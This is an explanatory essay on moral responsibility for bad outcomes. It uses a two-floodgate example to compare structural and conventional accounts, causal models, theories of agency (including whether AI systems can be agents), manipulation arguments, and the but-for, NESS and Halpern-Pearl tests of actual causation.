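# Responsibility for bad outcomes an agent determines and could have prevented

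## What does it mean to base responsibility on an agent's causal role?

In moral philosophy, outcome responsibility is moral responsibility for a state of the world, such as a flood or a death, rather than for an act or an attitude. Philosophers disagree about where it comes from. A structural account bases it on causal dependence. An agent is responsible for a bad outcome because its deliberation helped settle whether the outcome occurred, and another course open to it would have prevented the outcome. The rival view bases responsibility on convention, meaning any socially established rule, role or practice that assigns it. The two views often imply that the same person is responsible, so it is easy to miss that their reasons differ.

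An invented case helps distinguish them. Two keepers each control a flood gate above a valley, one on the east bank of the river and one on the west. The river rises overnight, both keepers leave their gates shut, and the valley floods. In the either-gate case, opening one gate would have saved the valley. In the both-gates case, the river was higher, and saving the valley would have required opening both gates. A flood does 1,000 units of harm, and opening a gate imposes a burden equivalent to 40 units.

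| East gate | West gate | Either-gate case | Both-gates case |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut | shut | flood, cost 1,000 | flood, cost 1,000 |
| open | shut | no flood, cost 40 | flood, cost 1,040 |
| shut | open | no flood, cost 40 | flood, cost 1,040 |
| open | open | no flood, cost 80 | no flood, cost 80 |

The top row shows what actually happened. In the either-gate case, the east keeper could have prevented the flood at a loss of 40, whatever the west keeper did. In the both-gates case, with the west gate shut, opening the east gate would only have added 40 to the loss. For now, "keeper" means only a person with a hand on the lever. Nobody has hired either keeper, and the valley has no custom about floods. The question is whether either can be responsible for the flood without a contract or a custom.

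### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many things "responsibility" can mean. Karin Boxer examines the story in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A court found him criminally responsible, and he is morally responsible for many deaths. Hart sorted these uses into four kinds, and Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, counted six. Five senses matter for the flood.

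Causal responsibility is the least demanding of these kinds. The rain has it because it helped cause the flood, though nobody blames the rain. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. If the valley employs a keeper on weeknights, the keeper is responsible for the gate on those nights, even when the river stays low. Hart used "role" broadly enough to cover two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Legal liability is exposure to penalties or orders to pay under the law. A statute might require the owner of the gates to compensate the farmers even if the owner was abroad and did nothing wrong.

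Suppose a floodgate keeper sees the river rising, knows that only opening her gate could save the valley, and leaves it shut. She is responsible for the flood in the sense discussed here, called outcome responsibility. Blameworthiness, which is being an appropriate target of blame, may require more. If the valley was empty and opening the gate would have drowned a town, she is still responsible for the flood, but blame seems out of place. She would have no such justification if she had left the gate shut to finish a game of cards. Vallentyne (2010) draws a similar distinction in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, where showing that an outcome flowed in the right way from someone's agency doesn't settle which duties or penalties follow from it.

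Causal responsibility does not guarantee outcome responsibility. If a three-year-old wanders into the gatehouse and pushes the lever that closes an open gate, the child causes the flood as surely as an adult would have. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that the capacities moral responsibility requires are not the same as causal powers. Very young children generally lack those capacities. Competent adults can also cause harm without being responsible for it. Vallentyne's example is a person who flicks a light switch that someone else has secretly wired to a bomb. This person can reflect and choose, but has no reason to expect an explosion. A workable thesis therefore needs one condition on the agent's capacities and another on the agent's information.

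### The thesis in four conditions

Put as a list, the structural thesis holds that something is responsible for a bad outcome when:

1. it is an agent, able to deliberate and to choose in the light of reasons;
2. its choice helped determine that the outcome occurred;
3. the outcome was avoidable for it, because it had another course open to it that would have prevented the outcome;
4. it was in a position to know this.

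The list is reconstructed from published accounts that overlap but differ slightly. Vallentyne requires an autonomous choice, a suitable causal relation between the choice and the outcome, and a belief about that relation that the agent has or reasonably should have. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) give three conditions that they call canonical: an appropriately autonomous choice, conduct that was a causal factor, and a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Unlike Vallentyne, they list avoidability separately but have no separate condition for knowledge.

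Both gaps have explanations. Vallentyne's causal condition partly covers avoidability, because it requires that the choice raised the chance of the outcome. If rain is certain to fall in a minute whatever anyone does, a person who opens an umbrella now is not responsible for the rain. Braham and van Hees accept that knowledge matters but postpone discussing it. They assume that every agent knows everything about the situation except what the others will do, including all the available actions and the outcome of each combination. This assumption fits the keepers well enough if each knows the table of costs and neither can see the other's gate.

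Philosophers dispute the fourth condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, one question is whether agents must be aware that their conduct is wrong all things considered, or whether a weaker requirement is enough, such as believing that it has the features that make it wrong or being able to become aware of those features. Philosophers also dispute the third condition. Most of its critics follow Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even when they could not have done otherwise.

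A more radical doubt is whether anyone is responsible for outcomes at all. The usual argument that people are relies on a principle of Carolina Sartorio's, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It holds that an agent who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided the agent meets the conditions on knowledge. The keeper is responsible for leaving the gate shut, which helped cause the flood, so she is also responsible for the flood. Andrew Khoury rejects the parallel step for blame, arguing that only the moral quality of a person's willing can make the person blameworthy, not what the willing leads to.

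Vallentyne has some sympathy with this. If two people throw rocks at a window with the same intention and a gust of wind makes one of them miss, he thinks both are, in the strictest sense, responsible only for their mental states, since the wind reflects nothing about either thrower. But he also defines a broader responsibility for outcomes that agents cause by autonomous choice and foresee, or should foresee. Anyone who thinks the successful thrower owes the householder for the window needs this broader notion, which is the one the structural thesis is about. The drawback of the broader notion is that two equally careless keepers can differ in outcome responsibility merely because it rained on one of them.

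On the opposing view, responsibility exists because a practice assigns it. The modern source of this view is P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper on resentment and the other attitudes with which people respond to one another's good or ill will. Suppose the custom in the valley is that gatekeepers answer for floods, and it then changes so that the miller answers instead. On a simple version of the view, the responsibility moves to the miller, even though the gates stay where they were. On the structural account, the change matters only so far as it alters what somebody could do or know. Vallentyne objects to the practice view that past practices were flawed in many ways and present ones are unlikely to be perfect. But much ordinary responsibility plainly does come from social life. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, points out that parents have a responsibility to make sure their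 children are fed, not just to try.

Vincent's position is harder to dismiss on the structural account, because it gives causation a place. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) summarises her argument, causal responsibility is never enough for outcome responsibility. Outcomes have many causes, and singling one out takes a good reason, which role responsibility supplies. The four conditions narrow the candidates in a different way, by excluding the rain, the child, and everyone too far away to reach a gate. Vincent also counts duties that come from a person's moral position as role responsibilities, and Boxer suggests that Hart's category might have to be broad enough to make "moral agent" itself a role. On that broad reading, requiring a role is not a serious problem for the structural account, since no society has to create the role of moral agent. If the role has to be an office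 or a job, the two positions do disagree.

### A causal model of the flood

A causal model makes the talk of dependence exact. It consists of variables, which stand for the things that could have been different, and equations, which state how each variable depends on others. Let *E* be 1 if the east gate is open and 0 if it is shut, let *W* do the same for the west gate, and let *F* be 1 if the valley floods and 0 if it stays dry. The two versions of the case then have different equations:

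- Either-gate case: *F* = (1 − *E*) × (1 − *W*)
- Both-gates case: *F* = 1 − (*E* × *W*)

With both gates shut, *E* and *W* are 0, and both equations give *F* = 1, the flood that occurred. If *E* changes to 1 while *W* stays at 0, the first equation gives (1 − 1) × (1 − 0) = 0, so the valley stays dry, but the second gives 1 − (1 × 0) = 1, so the valley still floods. Changing only *W* gives the same results. In the both-gates case, which the second equation describes, the flood disappears only when both variables change.

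The result is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that a causal model determines whether such claims are true, or how probable they are, and predicts the effects of interventions. An intervention is a change from outside the system that sets one variable directly. It need not be a person's act, according to the encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability*. A falling tree that knocks the east gate open would count. Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, the equations also have a direction. Pumping the valley dry does not open a gate, even though opening a gate can keep the valley dry. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* introduces such equations alongside graphs that show the direction with arrows, which here would run from *E* to *F* and from *W* to *F*.

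The equations also show that "helped determine" can describe two different relations. In the either-gate case, the flood can't happen unless the east gate is shut, but shutting it doesn't guarantee the flood, since the west keeper might still open the other gate. In the both-gates case, a shut east gate guarantees the flood but isn't necessary, since a shut west gate would also be enough. Philosophers' tests of causation differ on which of these relations matters.

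People can also act the same way in two cases even though their actions depend on each other differently. Suppose that in the both-gates case the west keeper copies whatever happens at the east gate, which adds the equation *W* = *E*. Setting *E* to 1 now makes *W* equal to 1 as well, and the valley stays dry. Setting *W* to 1 from outside leaves *E* at 0, and the valley floods. Both gates were shut, as before, but the flood now depends on the east keeper alone, and an observer who knew only what the two keepers did that night could not tell the two cases apart.

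We have to decide which variables belong in a model on grounds from outside the model. Braham and van Hees, whose models are games with a fixed list of players, admit that the choice of players is not neutral, and illustrate this with a puzzle from Helen Beebee. Someone promises to water a neighbour's plant but forgets, and the plant dies. The plant would also have lived had the Queen of England watered it, so the reasoning that makes the forgetful neighbour a cause may make the Queen one too. Braham and van Hees avoid this result by leaving her out of the game. In the valley, a villager who stayed in bed could perhaps have climbed to the east gatehouse and pulled the lever. If we leave the villager out only because of custom, we have brought convention back in before calculating anything. A structural account can exclude the villager only on the ground that the villager could not have reached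 the gatehouse or had no way of knowing about the river.

### "Determination" and "structure"

Causal determination, the notion used in the thesis, is easily confused with determinism. An agent's choice causally determines an outcome when it settles, alone or with other factors, whether the outcome occurs. Determinism is the doctrine that the past and the laws of nature make every event inevitable, including human choices. Because determinism concerns what came before a choice rather than what followed from it, a keeper's choice can determine a flood even if earlier causes determined the choice. If her upbringing fixed what she would do that night, the model gains a variable for upbringing with an arrow into *E*, and the arrow from *E* to *F* stays where it was.

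The two ideas are distinct, but Vallentyne's account connects them where responsibility is concerned. If determinism is true, every probability was already 0 or 1 before the choice, so no choice raises the chance of anything, and no one is responsible for any outcome. Anyone who thinks responsibility is compatible with determinism therefore has to replace his causal condition. *A Theory of Structural Determination* also uses "determination" in a technical sense, for a relation between variables that holds when the values of some suffice, within a certain range of possibilities, for the value of another. *E* and *W* together determine *F* in this sense, but this implies nothing about free will.

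"Structure" has a similar problem. The causal structure of the case is the pattern of dependence in the equations, while a social structure is a pattern of offices and duties. *Responsibility in the Thought of F.A. Hayek* uses the social sense when it describes Hart's role responsibility as arising from a person's position within a social structure. "She is responsible because of her place in the structure" could therefore express either of two opposed theories. Writers on free will use the word in a third sense. They call Frankfurt's theory structural because it concerns the structure of a person's will, specifically whether the person endorses, on reflection, the desires that move them. In his example, two addicts both take the drug, but one is glad to have the craving and the other hates it. A causal account of responsibility could use this idea to explain what makes something an agent,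 but it does not have to.

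## What makes something an agent, if its deliberation is itself caused?

The structural thesis applies only to agents, so it needs a way to identify them that does not rely on rules or roles. Work on causal models defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A person bailing water out of a flooded kitchen usually meets this definition. Rain does not, because it would fall on the same hills whether the water ran to the sea or into the kitchen.

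MacDermott, Fox and colleagues develop this idea in a series of blog posts, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, partly to help researchers judge which AI systems are agents. They start with two undemanding requirements, that an agent must have options and that its actions must have effects. A thermostat meets both, because it can turn a heater on or off, which warms or cools the room. They give most weight to a third requirement, adaptation, which means that the results of an agent's behaviour help explain why it behaves that way.

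### Object-level and mechanism variables

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because water makes his grass green. An ordinary causal model has one variable for the sprinkler and one for the greenness of the grass, with an arrow from sprinkler to grass. They call these object-level variables and add a mechanism variable for each. The sprinkler's mechanism variable represents Mr Jones's policy, the rule by which he decides whether to water, and the grass's represents how the grass responds to water.

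If someone replaces the lawn with a variety that needs less water, the grass's mechanism changes and Mr Jones will probably water less. The model needs an arrow from the grass's mechanism to his policy to represent this adaptation. Mr Jones only has to know how his grass behaves before he chooses, so the arrow doesn't imply backward causation, even though the effect of watering seems to produce the watering. If a neighbour dyes the lawn green after Mr Jones has set the sprinkler, the object-level variable changes but his policy stays the same.

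The flood gates show why the extra variables are needed. Let *H* be 1 when the river stands above two metres and 0 otherwise. A conscientious keeper at the east gate opens it exactly when the river is high, so *E* = *H*. If a float that lifts the gate at two metres replaces her, the equation is still *E* = *H*, and you could not tell from a year of records which of them had been working the gate. Then workmen re-dig the channel so that opening the east gate pours the river into the valley, and the equation for the flood becomes *F* = *E*. A keeper who knows about the digging now leaves the gate shut in high water, while the float still lifts it.

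| What works the gate | High river, old channel | High river, re-dug channel |
|---|---|---|
| conscientious, informed keeper | opens | stays shut |
| float set at two metres | opens | opens |
| controller that adjusts its setting after each flood | opens | opens at first, later stays shut |

The adjusting controller counts as an agent on this definition, though a slow one. Chai and Railton (2025) reach similar verdicts in *Agency in Humans and AI* by treating agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions, including representing the environment, planning and learning. A motion-sensitive light switch has very little agency because its responses are fixed. But they see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is a limited agent, since it learns the layout of a room and turns itself on and off as the dust varies.

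Whether the float counts as an agent depends on what else the model includes. The engineer who installed it wanted a dry valley and would reset it after hearing about the new channel. MacDermott and colleagues allow for adaptation at different speeds. A cold person puts on a coat, for example, while a species evolves warmer fur over many generations. The engineer and the float adapt as one system over a month, but the float doesn't adapt by itself on the night of a flood.

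The keepers in the original case are harder to classify, because both left their gates shut. Suppose the east keeper cares only about her own losses. She would lose 40 units by opening her gate, and the 1,000 units of flood damage would all fall on other people. She leaves it shut whether opening it would save the valley, drown it or do nothing, so in a model that contains only the gates and the flood, she looks like a jammed gate. But her choice does respond to consequences, though only to those that affect her. If 100 of the 1,000 units were damage to her own house and the west gate were shut, she would open her gate in the either-gate case, losing 40 to save 100. In the both-gates case she would leave it shut, because opening it would save nothing.

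MacDermott and colleagues say that agency is relative to the variables in the model. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in the model of his lawn, though he can still walk around his garden. A model used to judge responsibility therefore has to include whatever the agent does care about. If the thesis required a keeper to adapt to the flood, a keeper who was completely indifferent to the valley would have an excuse.

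### What responsibility requires beyond agency

The adjusting controller is an agent in this sense, but hardly anyone would think it morally responsible for a flood. Most accounts of responsibility require a richer sensitivity to reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require an action to come from a process that is moderately responsive to reasons, including moral as well as self-interested ones. R. Jay Wallace requires the ability to grasp moral reasons and to regulate one's behaviour by them. Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) lists both among the conditions philosophers have proposed for free action in a deterministic world.

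These conditions separate the controller from the indifferent keeper. The controller responds to floods because its sensors record them. If opening the gate would drown a traveller on the path below, the controller could not take that into account. The keeper can understand that the farmers will lose their homes and see this as a reason to open the gate, but she doesn't act on it. Responsiveness to reasons has to be a capacity that people can fail to use, because if it meant always responding correctly, nobody could be responsible for ignoring a moral reason.

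People are responsible for their beliefs and intentions in a way that they are not responsible for headaches, hunger or their age. Malmgren (2019), in *On fundamental responsibility*, explains this partly by direct deliberative leverage. A person has this leverage over a state if deliberation can produce the state without any further action or attitude in between, and if this is part of how states of that type normally work. When the keeper deliberates about the river and concludes that she will leave the gate shut, she thereby intends to leave it shut. Concluding that she ought not to feel tired does not make her any less tired.

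The emphasis on "direct" answers Pamela Hieronymi's challenge to the natural view that people control their attitudes because they can reflect on them and change them. Reflection alone changes nothing, and changing an attitude sounds like another intentional action. An account of responsibility for actions would then rest on a further action, which would also need explaining. Malmgren avoids this regress by treating leverage as a fact about how the mind is built, so the keeper performs no extra act to turn her conclusion into an intention.

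Malmgren also requires that the state be open to introspection, so leverage alone isn't sufficient. Her subject is why beliefs and intentions can be rational or irrational, so applying her account to floods is a reconstruction, but it fits the structural thesis well. The keeper has leverage over her intention, the intention fixes the position of the gate, and the gate helps determine the flood. Malmgren calls responsibility for an intention fundamental and responsibility for its foreseen consequences derivative. The account also explains why the two keepers are separate agents. The east keeper can shout across the river, but she cannot form the west keeper's intention by deliberating, however well.

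Researchers who ask whether AI systems could meet such conditions disagree partly about what the conditions are. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that free will in AI is less far-fetched than people might expect, and attributes earlier negative answers partly to stricter requirements. Verschure (2026) defends a strict set in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. According to *Free will is not an illusion*, in The Brighter Side of News, the capacities include imagining events beyond the present scene, having several real options, governing oneself by norms and keeping commitments over time. A companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, adds that the system must be motivated by its own needs rather than by a reward that someone else supplies. *Хто винен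 у помилках ШІ* ("Who is to blame for AI's mistakes"), from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, reports that no current AI system meets these criteria. It also reports that the systems involved in two safety incidents in 2026 failed at least three of the six, because people had set their goals and rules from outside and could change them. Much of the experimental work on Verschure's theory remains to be done.

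### If earlier events fixed the deliberation

An agent could satisfy all these conditions even if its deliberation were the inevitable result of events before its birth. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1800 and the laws of nature made it inevitable that the east keeper would think as she did, leave her gate shut and let the valley flood. She had no control over the laws or the state of the world in 1800, so it seems that she settled nothing.

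The usual reply is that the flood still depended on her deliberation. Let *U* be 1 if her upbringing made her careful and 0 if it made her careless, and let *D* be 1 if her deliberation ends in a decision to open the gate. In a deterministic version of the either-gate case, *D* = *U* and *E* = *D*, and the equation for the flood stays the same. If her upbringing made her careless and the west gate is shut, *U* and *W* are 0 and the valley floods. If we then set *D* to 1 but leave her upbringing unchanged, the gate opens (*E* = 1) and the valley doesn't flood (*F* = 0).

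A second keeper's gate has rusted shut. For her, *E* is 0 whatever *D* is, so deciding to open the gate would have changed nothing. Determinism may be true of both keepers, but only the second would have had a flood whatever she decided. MacDermott and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they say that an agent's decision can be causally influenced, as long as there is a sense in which it could go one way or another.

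The reply refutes fatalism, the idea that deliberation makes no difference, but it doesn't show that the keeper is responsible. Setting *U* to 1 would also have kept the valley dry, so the flood depended on her upbringing as well as her deliberation. It isn't obvious why responsibility should stop at *D* rather than pass back to *U*. A defender of the structural thesis can answer that an upbringing isn't an agent, and that the people who brought her up couldn't have foreseen this flood. That answer fails if the earlier cause is someone who knew exactly what she would do and arranged it.

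### Manipulated deliberation

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, which Buckareff sets out in detail, uses causes of exactly this sort. In every case a Professor Plum murders a Ms White for selfish reasons, while satisfying Fischer and Ravizza's condition, Wallace's and two others. The cases differ in what lies behind his decision:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes him reason more selfishly and guarantees that he decides to kill. Without the button he would not have done so.
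2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they never intervene afterwards.
3. A strict upbringing at home and in his community gave Plum the same habits of reasoning.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the button case. He then argues that no step from one case to the next introduces a difference that could make Plum responsible, so ordinary people in a deterministic world aren't responsible either. He says manipulation by a machine that had formed by chance would undermine Plum's responsibility just as much as manipulation by other people.

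Appealing to dependence does not help here, because White's death depends on Plum's deliberation in all four cases, including the one with the button. In each case, she would have lived if he had decided differently. Anyone who thinks the button excuses Plum must therefore accept that dependence on an agent's deliberation is not enough for responsibility. Michael McKenna instead defends what philosophers call a hard-line reply, which holds that if the manipulated Plum meets every reasonable condition on free action, he is responsible, however strange that seems.

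Buckareff gives a soft-line reply, which looks for a relevant difference between the cases. He starts from a familiar problem about action. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and who is so unnerved by this thought that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally, because the desire caused it in the wrong way. Christopher Peacocke's example puts another person in the causal chain. A neurophysiologist reads someone's intentions and stimulates their nerves to produce exactly the movements they intended, but the neurophysiologist controls those movements.

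Buckareff holds that Plum's deliberation in the button case goes wrong in the same way. To exercise agency, a person must both start the process and guide it to its end. Plum starts it by setting out to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists then guide it to the conclusion they want. On this view Plum doesn't decide anything, so he can't be responsible for the decision. Determinism alone doesn't have this effect, because it adds no outside party to the process. Buckareff also points out that the button would undermine Plum's agency even if it only made the decision very likely, because the neuroscientists would still be guiding the process.

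The causal definition of agency allows a further test of this reply. Suppose that killing White would have brought Plum no benefit. If the scientists only pressed a button once, Plum, reasoning selfishly, would presumably have let her live, so his behaviour still adapts to its consequences. If they stood by, ready to push his reasoning back towards murder whatever he stood to gain, his behaviour would follow their aims rather than his own. Buckareff's description fits the second arrangement, since he says that any feedback in the process leads back to the scientists. Pereboom's button, pressed just before the deliberation begins, looks more like the first. Pereboom compares it to learning that the home team has lost, which can make people more selfish for a while without ending their agency. Buckareff answers that nobody uses a football result to steer a person to a chosen decision, which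 is true but doesn't show that Plum has stopped deliberating.

Buckareff limits his argument to direct manipulation and admits that Pereboom could restart his argument from the case of the programmed Plum. None of the four conditions of the structural thesis concerns an agent's history. If determinism leaves Plum another course of action in the relevant sense, the thesis implies that the programmed Plum and the strictly trained Plum are responsible for White's death. Under the thesis, the programmers can be responsible too, since one death can depend on several people's choices. Anyone who rejects this conclusion about Plum has to add a condition about how agents come to reason as they do.

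### Steward's case for open alternatives

Pereboom and Buckareff both assume that agency is compatible with determinism. Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, rejects this assumption. She argues that if determinism is true, nothing can be an agent, and since only agents can be morally responsible, nobody is morally responsible. Her argument doesn't depend on the worry, shared by many philosophers, that it would be unfair to blame people who couldn't have done otherwise.

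The argument for the middle step is that an agent has a two-way power, to do something or not to do it, and uses it to settle what happens at the time of acting. Desires and decisions don't settle this, however strong they are, because the agent still has to act. If the past and the laws of nature had already made one movement of the keeper's arm inevitable, she would have nothing left to settle. Steward contrasts this with the standard theory, on which an action is a bodily movement that beliefs, desires and intentions cause "in the right way". She doubts that anyone has explained the right way without assuming that the agent was the source of the movement.

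Part of Steward's evidence comes from developmental psychology. Very young infants already treat some things as sources of their own motion, and experiments by Shaun Nichols suggest that people think of agents as able to act or not. Steward accepts that this way of thinking could be confused, but argues that we should assume by default that it tracks a real difference, since it probably evolved because it was useful. But the difference might be that cats and keepers, unlike stones, adapt what they do when the consequences change, which would be useful for an infant to notice whether or not determinism is true.

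The disagreement is about what "settle" means. In the causal model, the keeper's choice settles whether the valley floods as long as a different choice would change the outcome. For Steward, a choice settles something only if nothing earlier had already made the result inevitable. The structural thesis, as it stands, requires only the first, weaker sense. A reader convinced by Steward would have to restrict the thesis to worlds where the future is open.

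Even then, the openness that Steward requires would not show that the flood was avoidable. She allows that a bored cat may be an agent even if it cannot stop itself from stalking a mouse, provided it can vary its route or speed. By the same standard, a keeper playing cards would be an agent if she could play one card or another, even if she could not have brought herself to go to the gate. Steward also denies that omissions are exercises of agency, though she thinks people can be responsible for them and that a decision to omit may be an exercise of agency. Her argument therefore applies more directly to a keeper who decided to leave the gate shut than to one who never thought about it.

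### Why caused choices make burdens hard to justify

Even if people can be responsible for outcomes when determinism is true, others may wonder whether they can leave a person to bear the consequences of a bad choice. Stemplowska's *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis* examines this problem for harms that people bring on themselves. People are what T. M. Scanlon calls substantively responsible for an outcome if they have no complaint against others that it arose. The obvious reason to deny them a complaint is that they chose freely. But if, as Stemplowska assumes, the state of the world before their birth made their choices inevitable, making them bear the consequences starts to resemble the medieval practice of putting pigs on trial for theft.

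Scanlon thinks people have no complaint about a harm if others gave them a good enough opportunity to avoid it. In his example, a town removes toxic waste after warning everyone and fencing off the site. A woman called Curious hears the warning, climbs the fence to look, and falls ill. Scanlon thinks she has no complaint, even if she was always going to climb the fence. He compares the warning to a vaccine that works for 95% of people when nobody can tell in advance who the other 5% are. The vaccine reduces everyone's risk, including that of people who later catch the disease.

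Stemplowska finds three faults in the comparison between a warning and an imperfect vaccine. First, we can often predict who will ignore a warning, as we can with acquaintances who text while driving, so for them the warning is more like a vaccine known in advance to be useless. Second, the warning in this case caused the harm by arousing the woman's curiosity. A closer parallel would be a vaccine that always prevents the disease but drives 5% of those who take it to suicide. Third, Scanlon holds that a scheme that gives a perfect vaccine to 95% of people, chosen at random, and a placebo to the rest fails to protect those who get the placebo. Stemplowska replies that everyone in that scheme also starts with a 95% chance of immunity, so it protects people no less than the imperfect vaccine does.

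Her own proposal justifies fewer burdens. She argues that even in a deterministic world, people lose their complaint if they risk harm to themselves with no regard for the undue burdens they will then ask others to share. Her reason is that others shouldn't end up with less simply because somebody disregards their interests. This argument depends on what the careless person's attitude was, but it doesn't require them to have had ultimate control over it.

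Suppose the flood also wrecks the east keeper's house, and she asks the farmers to help pay for repairs. If she left the gate shut because she assumed they would pay, Stemplowska's argument allows them to refuse. The argument doesn't allow them to refuse if she took the risk because she reasonably believed her savings would cover any damage, even though the river, the gate and the flood were the same.

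## When does an agent's choice determine an outcome?

Under the structural thesis, an agent is responsible for a bad outcome only if its choice helped determine the outcome. To apply this condition, we need a test for causation in a particular case. The general claim "shut gates cause floods" could be true even if the valley flooded this time because a dam burst. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls such general claims type causality and claims about particular events actual causality. Responsibility for the flood depends on actual causality. The main tests for actual causality agree about the either-gate case, where opening one gate would have saved the valley, but disagree about the both-gates case.

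### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) describes this as perhaps the test courts use most in injury claims. In the either-gate case, the valley would have stayed dry if either keeper had opened her gate, so under this test each keeper caused the flood by leaving her gate shut. In the both-gates case, opening only one gate would not have prevented the flood, so neither keeper caused it.

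The second result is hard to accept, because the valley would have stayed dry if both gates had been open. Each keeper can truthfully say that the other's shut gate would have flooded the valley anyway. Hiller and Heitzig (2021), in *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation*, object that the test also counts too many causes, since a person's birth is a but-for cause of whatever they do in their fifties. This is only a small problem for the structural thesis, because its other conditions exclude the keeper's parents, who could not have known about this flood. The test's failure to count some causes matters more, because under the thesis a keeper who fails the causal condition is not responsible, whatever she knew or could have done.

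### The NESS test

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a test that avoids this result, and the legal scholar Richard Wright worked it out in detail. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). This means that some set of events that actually happened, including the act, was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without the act. Hiller and Heitzig give the example of five people who push a car over a cliff when three could have moved it. No one's push passes the but-for test. But any three pushes are sufficient and any two are not, so all five pushes are causes.

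In the both-gates case, the high river and the shut east gate are enough for a flood, but the high river alone is not. The east keeper is therefore a cause, and so is the west keeper, by the same reasoning. In the either-gate case, a sufficient set must contain both shut gates, and without either one it is no longer enough for a flood. So on the NESS test, each keeper is a cause in both cases.

The test depends heavily on what "sufficient" means, and Halpern argues that the test's defenders have not defined it. In an example from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. David's shot killed her, yet poisoning the tea and drinking it look like a sufficient set for her death, with the poisoning as a necessary element. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, which she wasn't.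 Halpern replies that the smaller set was already sufficient, because Pamela would either be alive when the poison took effect and die from it, or already be dead. It is also unclear which other conditions the set must include, since some people might be immune to the poison or someone might have had an antidote.

Another difficulty is deciding which events can go into the set. Wright considers two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent, when 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the set includes the first defendant's full 15 units, the other 13 seem unnecessary, since 15 are sufficient alone. But the first defendant also discharged at least 4 units, and if the set includes only that fact, the 13 are necessary. Halpern thinks the answer should depend on what the first defendant could have done. If a switch released either 15 units or none, smaller amounts are irrelevant, but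 if the defendant could control the flow, they are relevant. The gates are like the switch, since each is either open or shut.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl replaced the undefined notion of sufficiency with operations on a causal model. Their idea is that an outcome may depend on an act only once we have fixed some other variables. In their definition, an act is a cause of an outcome if it meets the following conditions:

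1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. We can fix some of the other variables, at their actual values or at different ones, so that changing the act makes the outcome disappear.
3. With those variables fixed and the act left as it was, the outcome still occurs. It must also still occur if we return any of the variables on the path from the act to the outcome to their actual values.
4. The description of the act contains nothing superfluous. Leaving the gate shut and sneezing is not a cause if leaving the gate shut is enough.

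In the both-gates case, where *F* = 1 − (*E* × *W*), the east keeper meets condition 1 because her gate was shut and the valley flooded. If we hold *W* at 1, as if the west gate had been open, setting *E* to 1 gives *F* = 0, which meets condition 2, and leaving *E* at 0 gives *F* = 1, which meets condition 3. She is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is the west keeper. The either-gate case is simpler because the flood already depends on each gate while the other stays shut.

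Condition 3 deals with cases like Pamela's. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, both throws are causes. To separate them, Halpern and Pearl add variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Suppose we take away Suzy's throw to make the bottle depend on Billy's. Condition 3 then lets us return "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value, false. The bottle survives even though Billy throws, so his throw fails the condition, while Suzy's meets it.

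The original 2001 definition was too permissive in some other cases. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C shoots him. A loads the gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots the prisoner. If B had fired and C had not, the death would have depended on A's loading, so A's loading counts as a cause under the original definition. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl ruled this out by requiring the outcome to persist even if we make only some of the imagined changes. If we remove C's shot but leave B's gun unfired, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause.

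The NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definition agree about the keepers, and a result in Halpern (2008), *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, helps explain why. Halpern states a version of the NESS test within causal models and gives conditions under which it is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition. All the examples that he and Pearl had discussed meet those conditions.

### When several causes are each sufficient

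Halpern changed the definition again in 2015, and this time the verdict on the both-gates case changed too. We can now hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Suzy's throw still counts as the cause, because we can hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit, and then without her throw the bottle survives. But in the both-gates case the west gate was actually shut, and with it shut the valley floods whatever the east keeper does, so her leaving the east gate shut is not a cause by itself. Opening both gates would prevent the flood, so the two shut gates together are a cause, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause".

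| Test | Either-gate case | Both-gates case |
|---|---|---|
| but-for | each keeper is a cause | neither is a cause |
| NESS | each is a cause | each is a cause |
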